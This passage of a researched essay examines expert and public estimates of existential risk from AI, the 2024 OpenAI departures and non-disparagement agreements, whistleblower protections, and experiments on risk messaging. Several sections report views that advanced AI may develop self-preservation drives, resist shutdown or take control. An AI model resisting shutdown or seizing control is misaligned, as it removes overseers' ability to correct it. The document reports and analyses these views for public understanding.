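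The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that they did it by hand and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. If all five categories are versions of one fear, it accounts for about 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, or less if some answers are in more than one category. At least 88% of researchers would still be most worried about something else.

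O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That objection is fair for the single figures that reach the news, but AI Impacts' full results do show a lot of uncertainty. An open question about one worry also hides how seriously people take all their other worries.

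### Experts and the public

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of American adults did, according to Portfolio.hu. Both groups wanted more government regulation. In Britain, official statisticians found in 2023 that 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In the University College London survey, 9% of researchers thought so.

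For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues showed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public short descriptions of things AI might do, drawn from a list of 71 that ranged from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Compared with the public, the experts thought these developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development would be good overall.

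These results don't show that experts think extinction is less likely than the public does. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. An expert who expects AI to cure diseases and make people richer can tell Pew that its effect will be positive and also see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Likewise, people can dislike chatbots and fear for their jobs while thinking that talk of extinction is silly.

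College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2% for extinction by 2100 when answering in percentages, lower than the researchers' 5% or 10%. The comparison is rough because the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and mostly had no deadline. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who know more about AI are less worried about the worst case.

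### Why the experts disagree

Experts' estimates of existential risk from AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field ran to find out why. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

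He found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other experts see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to expect that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want developers to move more slowly.

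Asking whether experts see AI as a tool or as an agent with aims seems more useful for understanding their disagreement than comparing their p(doom) figures. A tool would have no more reason to resist being shut down than a spreadsheet does, but an agent might resist because shutdown would interfere with its aims. Experts who start from these different views can draw opposite conclusions from the same laboratory result.

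Field also asked how well people knew some basic AI safety terms. Of those surveyed, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

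Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his data show only a weak link. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in answers. A short reading about AI risk also barely changed people's opinions. People can also understand an idea without knowing the jargon, since 51% of the sample agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI.

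The survey's respondents were self-selected, as is usual, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. But the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

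### What trained forecasters say

Expertise in AI does not make researchers good at predicting the future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with good forecasting records, was 0.38%. News reports such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* often give only the 3% figure.

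Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates from the two groups ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The superforecasters deserve to be taken seriously because they have shown that they can weigh evidence without getting carried away by a dramatic story, whereas many specialists chose their field because they already thought it dangerous. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that could be settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The tournament also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are more out of date than those in AI Impacts' latest survey.

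The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later checks them. This should eventually show whose judgement deserves more trust, at least on shorter-term questions. In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article, summarises the article's conclusion that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

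LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The forecasting institute behind LEAP first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum page, records that the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

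Other panels have used a much lower bar than extinction, so their results, though alarming, provide little evidence about the end of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. In this Delphi study, participants answered anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and could then revise their answers. The experts judged that, if the world carries on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single very bad hurricane can cost that much. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

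### The people missing from the surveys

The opinions of frontier lab staff, who have the best view of the newest systems, are hard to measure. None of these surveys set out to sample them. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers published at certain conferences. It thinks lab researchers are probably under-represented because the labs now publish less at those conferences. In the University College London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

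The public hears from individual lab staff instead. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

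More than 1,250 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have signed an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. The signatures do not show how many of the signatories' colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

The insiders' estimates can't be averaged either, because their time spans and conditions differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams could still give a low overall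 estimate if they expected governments to step in soon.

An anonymous survey of everyone at one lab, with a published response rate, would be more informative than another dozen interviews, though lab managers may be reluctant to commission one.

### When powerful AI arrives

Experts also forecast when AI will match or surpass people, which is a separate question from how dangerous it will be. Somebody can expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think it will be safe. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

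In the 2024 round the date moved again, to 2042. These dates are even more sensitive to wording than the extinction estimates. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when all occupations could be automated, the estimate was 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. Doing every task would seem to include doing every job, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The question format also mattered, as people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while answers from people who gave the chance for fixed years implied 34.

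Researchers have also been badly wrong about some specific abilities. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. This is a good reason to distrust the later dates in their forecasts. Faster progress also leaves less time to make the systems safe, but it does not show that the researchers' extinction estimates are too low.

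In the autumn of 2026, some full-time forecasters shortened their AI timelines. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

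The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. This evidence is more direct than a 2024 survey of conference authors, but the forecast comes from a handful of people who share an office culture and a way of modelling the problem. If the estimate for that lab is wrong, all their dates could be wrong.

A small poll suggests that ordinary researchers were more divided. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published AI papers in early October. Thirty percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Even a random sample of this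 size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no figure, so it is hard to say how far he has moved from the 10 to 20% he gave for a takeover in 2023. The November warning covers a fixed period ending in 2029, whereas his other 2023 estimate, a 50% chance of humanity's future going irreversibly wrong, covered the ten years after somebody built powerful AI, whenever that might be.

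## 2024: the OpenAI departures and what former staff were free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they refused. The public learned of this after several safety staff left within a few months and a journalist looked into why so few of them would explain their departures.

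In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, had voted to fire him and later said publicly that he regretted it.

### Who left and what they said

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI's superalignment team in February 2024. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set it up in 2023 and, as Fortune (2024) reported, pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. When people asked Saunders online why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

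Daniel Kokotajlo left in April. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. Before joining, he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do anything a human can, might arrive in 2050. By the time he left, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he told his team much the same in an email.

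He gave a fuller account in June to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, whose article the NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he had told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He also described a safety board, run jointly with Microsoft, that was supposed to review new models before release. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft denied it and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo produced no documents, so readers could not tell which account was correct.

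Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in mid-May. In a friendly farewell message, Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned."

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat" to "shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his posts the same day. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time "until we reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2025), which also noted that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Leike described how managers had divided attention and resources, which he was very well placed to know as head of the team. He did not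 give a p(doom) or accuse anyone of breaking the law.

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team that week, less than a year after announcing it, and moved some of its members to other teams. Altman posted that he was sad to see Leike leave and that the company had more to do.

OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, in April for leaking information. In June he published a 165-page paper on how AI might get from GPT-4 to superintelligence and how dangerous that could be.

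In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He thought the others were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. His figures are rough because he had left four months earlier and was presumably relying on former colleagues, and because people could disagree about whether a researcher who has moved to another team still counts as safety staff.

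Saunders had earlier said "no comment", but in September he gave written testimony to a Senate committee. The team's leaders and many of its key researchers, he wrote, had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). He doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, and thought the pressure to develop AI quickly affected the whole industry.

### How the exit agreements worked

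On 17 May, a few hours after Leike's posts, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article on why former staff were so quiet. Piper had seen the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff.

The threat in them depended on how OpenAI paid its staff. Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. It vested over time, and technology employees generally assume that vested equity is theirs to keep, like salary already paid. But OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on the stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell.

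When employees left OpenAI, the company sent them a letter saying they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, which they thought they already owned. OpenAI offered no extra money for signing. The release came with a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for life. They also had to keep the agreement secret, and even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

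In a second article on 22 May, Vox described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign their exit papers, and most did. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, the company insisted on the deadline by email. It told another, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

After one man refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI gave him new papers that replaced the threat to cancel his equity with a warning that he would be shut out of future tender offers if he did not sign. He would then own shares that he might never be able to sell. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", although confidentiality agreements are common in the industry.

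The day after the first article, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which contained several passages giving OpenAI the power to cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter setting out the 60-day rule. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

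Altman's signature does not prove that he had read every clause. But without the leaked papers, the public would have had only conflicting accounts from a few unnamed former employees and a chief executive. His other claim, that OpenAI never took back any equity, may well be true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a company has no need to carry out the threat if nearly every departing employee signs.

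On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say who was still bound. It also did not promise that critics could always take part in tender offers, saying only that former staff had been able to sell in the past and that it did not expect this to change.

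Kokotajlo had refused to sign. His vested equity, which made up most of what he owned, was worth about $1.7 million by the estimate he gave Roose, or about $2 million according to TIME. Some later accounts, including *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026), say he forfeited it. OpenAI's memo implies he did not, since the memo covered people who had never signed. But he expected to lose the money when he refused in April, which is why people often cite the refusal as a sign of his sincerity.

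Even he was not free to say everything, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could call the company reckless but not publish its internal test results to show why.

### What silence could tell outsiders

Once the agreements became public, outsiders could no longer take reassurance from how few former OpenAI staff criticised the company. Before Vox's first article, they might reasonably have done so, because former staff had seen the company's work up close and had nothing obvious to lose by speaking.

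Suppose 100 people leave a lab, and 50 of them have serious worries about safety. If all of them are free to talk, perhaps 20 of the worried ones speak out. Of the 80 who stay silent, 30 are worried, so knowing that someone stayed silent lowers the chance that they are worried from 50% to 37.5%.

Now suppose all 100 have to sign an agreement like OpenAI's, and only one of the 50 worried people dares to speak. Of the 99 who stay silent, 49 (49.5%) are worried, so we can infer almost nothing from a person's silence about whether they are worried.

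Statisticians compare the two cases with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the person is worried and the evidence is their silence:

likelihood ratio = P(silent if worried) / P(silent if not worried)

This ratio is 0.6 divided by 1, or 0.6, when people are free to talk, and 0.98 under the agreement. A ratio of 1 would mean that the evidence had no bearing on the claim.

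These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Because of the agreement, outsiders could not take an employee's silence as reassurance. But the agreement was not a reason for alarm either, and outsiders would be wrong to assume that every silent employee was terrified.

The agreement also skewed what former staff did say. Those who signed could praise OpenAI but not criticize it, so a farewell message as hopeful as Sutskever's was permitted whatever its author thought. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders did not know to account for this.

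Former employees' silence has probably meant a little more since OpenAI released most of them from non-disparagement agreements, though confidentiality terms still bind them and some may worry about whether they can sell their shares. Some have spoken out. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused the company in their brief of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

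### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton and two other well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Sutskever and Leike did not sign.

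The letter argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems that they do not have to share, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not help much because it covers reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

They asked companies to make four commitments. The first was not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity. The second was to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The third was to let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

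The fourth and most far-reaching principle was that companies should not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have reason to dislike this, since it lets employees judge when those channels have failed. The signatories did accept that staff should use an anonymous reporting process first, once one existed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline and, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, to question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. The hotline meets part of the signatories' second request, but they also wanted a route to regulators and an outside body, which matters most to someone whose complaint is about the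 company's own leaders.

Saunders risked more than most of the others by speaking publicly, because he had signed the exit agreement to keep his right to sell his equity. OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he did not entirely trust this. He told TIME that the interview might cost him millions of dollars in equity.

Some sympathetic readers were disappointed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the *New York Times* article, the one about Bing, and Microsoft disputed it. A commentary from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, was harsher. It said that the signatories would have been more moving if they had just said publicly what was wrong, and that such clever people would always find a way to make a living.

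The second criticism is a bit easy to make when one's own savings are not at risk. The first is fair, but as Platformer acknowledged, confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges were so thin. By then OpenAI had released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it, but they still had to keep its secrets. They could therefore share their opinions fairly safely, but not many of the facts behind them. An outsider could not tell whether a signatory was holding back alarming evidence or had none.

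The letter is also weak evidence about extinction. It mentions human extinction once, as a possible result of losing control of AI, in a list of risks that begins with inequality. Like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, it gives no probability.

### Legal protection since 2024

The dispute over the exit papers helped persuade some lawmakers that existing law had a gap, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with co-sponsors from both parties.

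The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove anyone had broken the law, only that they had acted in good faith. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to make employees give up these rights, a provision aimed at agreements like OpenAI's.

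Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate had sent it to the health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it, but it had gone no further as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The act protects lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

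Laws like these mainly protect whistleblowers. A former employee who offers only a forecast, such as a 70% chance of disaster, mostly needs protection from contracts that forbid criticism.

### What happened to the 70%

Kokotajlo's forecast appeared in Roose's article on the day of the letter and became the best-known number from the 2024 departures. Roose wrote that Kokotajlo saw a 70% probability that advanced AI will "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity". Roose was paraphrasing Kokotajlo and gave no timeframe for the forecast.

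The two halves of that phrase cover very different futures. In symbols:

P(destroy or catastrophically harm) = P(destroy) + P(catastrophically harm without destroying) = 70%

Someone who gives extinction a 60% chance and a lesser catastrophe a 10% chance would fit this description, as would someone with those figures reversed. A disaster that killed a billion people would surely count as catastrophic harm, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if humanity recovered.

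The technology site Futurism kept the whole phrase in its headline, which survives in Best of AI's *OpenAI Insider Estimates 70 Percent Chance That AI Will Destroy or Catastrophically* (2024). Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* also reported the figure accurately in the text. But its headline took "human extinction" from the letter, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the group saw a 70% chance of extinction.

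Other reports left out catastrophic harm, the second half of Kokotajlo's estimate. According to Science Times' *OpenAI Employee Predicts Artificial Intelligence Will Soon Achieve AGI, Catastrophically Harm Humanity* (2024), he claimed a 70% chance that AI "will destroy humanity". The headline, however, mentioned only catastrophic harm. It also called him an OpenAI employee, though he had left in April, which was largely why he was free to speak.

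Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* cited Futurism for a 70% chance that AI "will end humanity", though Futurism's own headline was more carefully worded. According to the section heading above the figure, an OpenAI insider said AI would lead to "inevitable doom". But doom was far from inevitable by Kokotajlo's estimate, which left a 30% chance of avoiding extinction and any other catastrophe on that scale.

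One man's estimate was also attributed to the whole group. *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight*, an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says of the current and former staff that "they estimate up to a 70% chance" of catastrophic or extinction-level harm. None of the other twelve signatories had endorsed that number in the letter, and some may have thought it far too high.

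Kokotajlo was certainly far more worried than most researchers, but his 70% and the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey may not refer to the same outcomes. The survey question covered extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power, while Roose's phrase could include disasters from which people would recover. A reader who saw only the shortened versions might miss this difference and conclude that Kokotajlo thought extinction 14 times as likely as his peers did, though the true ratio could be smaller.

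Journalists caused some of the confusion, but Kokotajlo's own wording has also varied in later television and podcast appearances. On *The Daily Show* he spoke of a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad", and when the host asked what he meant, he answered "extinction", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. In a podcast interview in July 2026, as Hamamoto reports, he corrected himself, saying that the 70% covered a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control and that extinction was only one possibility within it.

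## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether warnings change minds

Since December 2022, several groups of researchers have tested whether warnings about AI change people's minds, mostly by showing them an article, a video or some headlines and then asking what they think. People tend to be more worried straight afterwards, but nobody has shown how long the worry lasts, or whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone who has worked at a frontier lab.

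### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory published one of the first of these studies in 2023. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten groups of 50, each shown a different item. Three of the items were videos: one of Elon Musk warning about AI, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven were articles, one each from CNBC, Salon, Vox, *The Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *AD*, and two from another Dutch newspaper, *Trouw*. The *AD* article came closest to a warning from an insider, because it was about a former Google executive who was now warning of AI's dangers.

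Participants answered the same questions before and after. For "Human Extinction Events", they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI only afterwards or moved it up their list. The Existential Risk Observatory accepts "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". For "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century.

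By the first measure, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about 4.8 points more than articles did.

Random variation between people's first and second answers cannot explain much of the 40%. It would have led about as many people to drop AI from their lists as to add it, but fewer than one in ten had listed AI the first time.

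A more serious problem is that the design invites people to give the answer the study seems to want. Imagine that a researcher asks Dana for three things that could end humanity, and she writes nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. She then watches a video about AI killing everyone, and the researcher asks her again. Dana can hardly miss the point of the exercise. She may add AI to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect, or simply because it is fresh in her mind. The measured change is therefore a mixture:

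change in answers = persuasion + reminder + wish to oblige

Georgiadis could measure only the total. She had no control group, meaning people who answer the same questions without seeing a warning.

In April 2023, the Observatory's follow-up study used the same design with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a 0-to-10 rating of concern.

| Item | Mean rise in estimated chance of extinction | Mean rise in concern (0–10) |
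|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of AI development | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN video with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC item with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
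| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Hinton, who was still at Google that month, was the only frontier lab employee among the featured speakers, and the article about him did poorly. The outlet and the headline could explain this, so it doesn't show that insiders are unpersuasive. Only 55% of the article's readers said they trusted the outlet, Fox News, to some degree, compared with more than 80% for the outlets that did best. The headline quoted Hinton as saying only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", which is much milder than Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown.

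The groups were also small, with 50 people in each. On the "Human Extinction Events" measure, awareness rose for 48% of those who read Yudkowsky and about 30% of those who saw either Fox News item. The margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 19 points, so it could be due to chance.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also questioned people before and after reading. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it, and found little sign that it does. They gave another group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

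Those 97 people became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data on the first change were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. But the result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to an existential threat.

One possible explanation is that the team repeated the question about society word for word but changed the statements about loss of control. People may find it easier to give the expected answer when they recognise the question. This can't fully explain the result, because the questions about safety testing also changed and confidence in testing still fell. However, all participants got the questions in the same order, so the new questions, rather than the reading, may have caused some of that fall.

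### Comparing randomly chosen groups

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing at random who sees a warning. The groups should then be alike on average, and any difference in their answers afterwards, beyond what chance would produce, is the treatment effect:

treatment effect = average answer with the warning − average answer without it

People who see the warning may still guess what the researchers expect, but they have no earlier answer to revise.

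In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Johanna describes an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

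The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers chose 7, or "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who chose 1 was a third of the share in the control group. Readers also found this article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

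She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the statistics were "a bit of a mess". She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than emotion could have caused the differences. Otto raised this possibility in a comment. The comparison with the control group is more trustworthy because it depends only on the random assignment having worked.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

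Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, the second's covered present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

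The researchers then asked participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. People who had read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. A 0.25-point rise is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point while everyone else's rating stays the same.

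The third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10. The rise was 0.31, a smaller fraction of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of that many tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each result.

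The capability question is also a little ambiguous. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone who thinks AI could cause extinction but probably won't might not know which half to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

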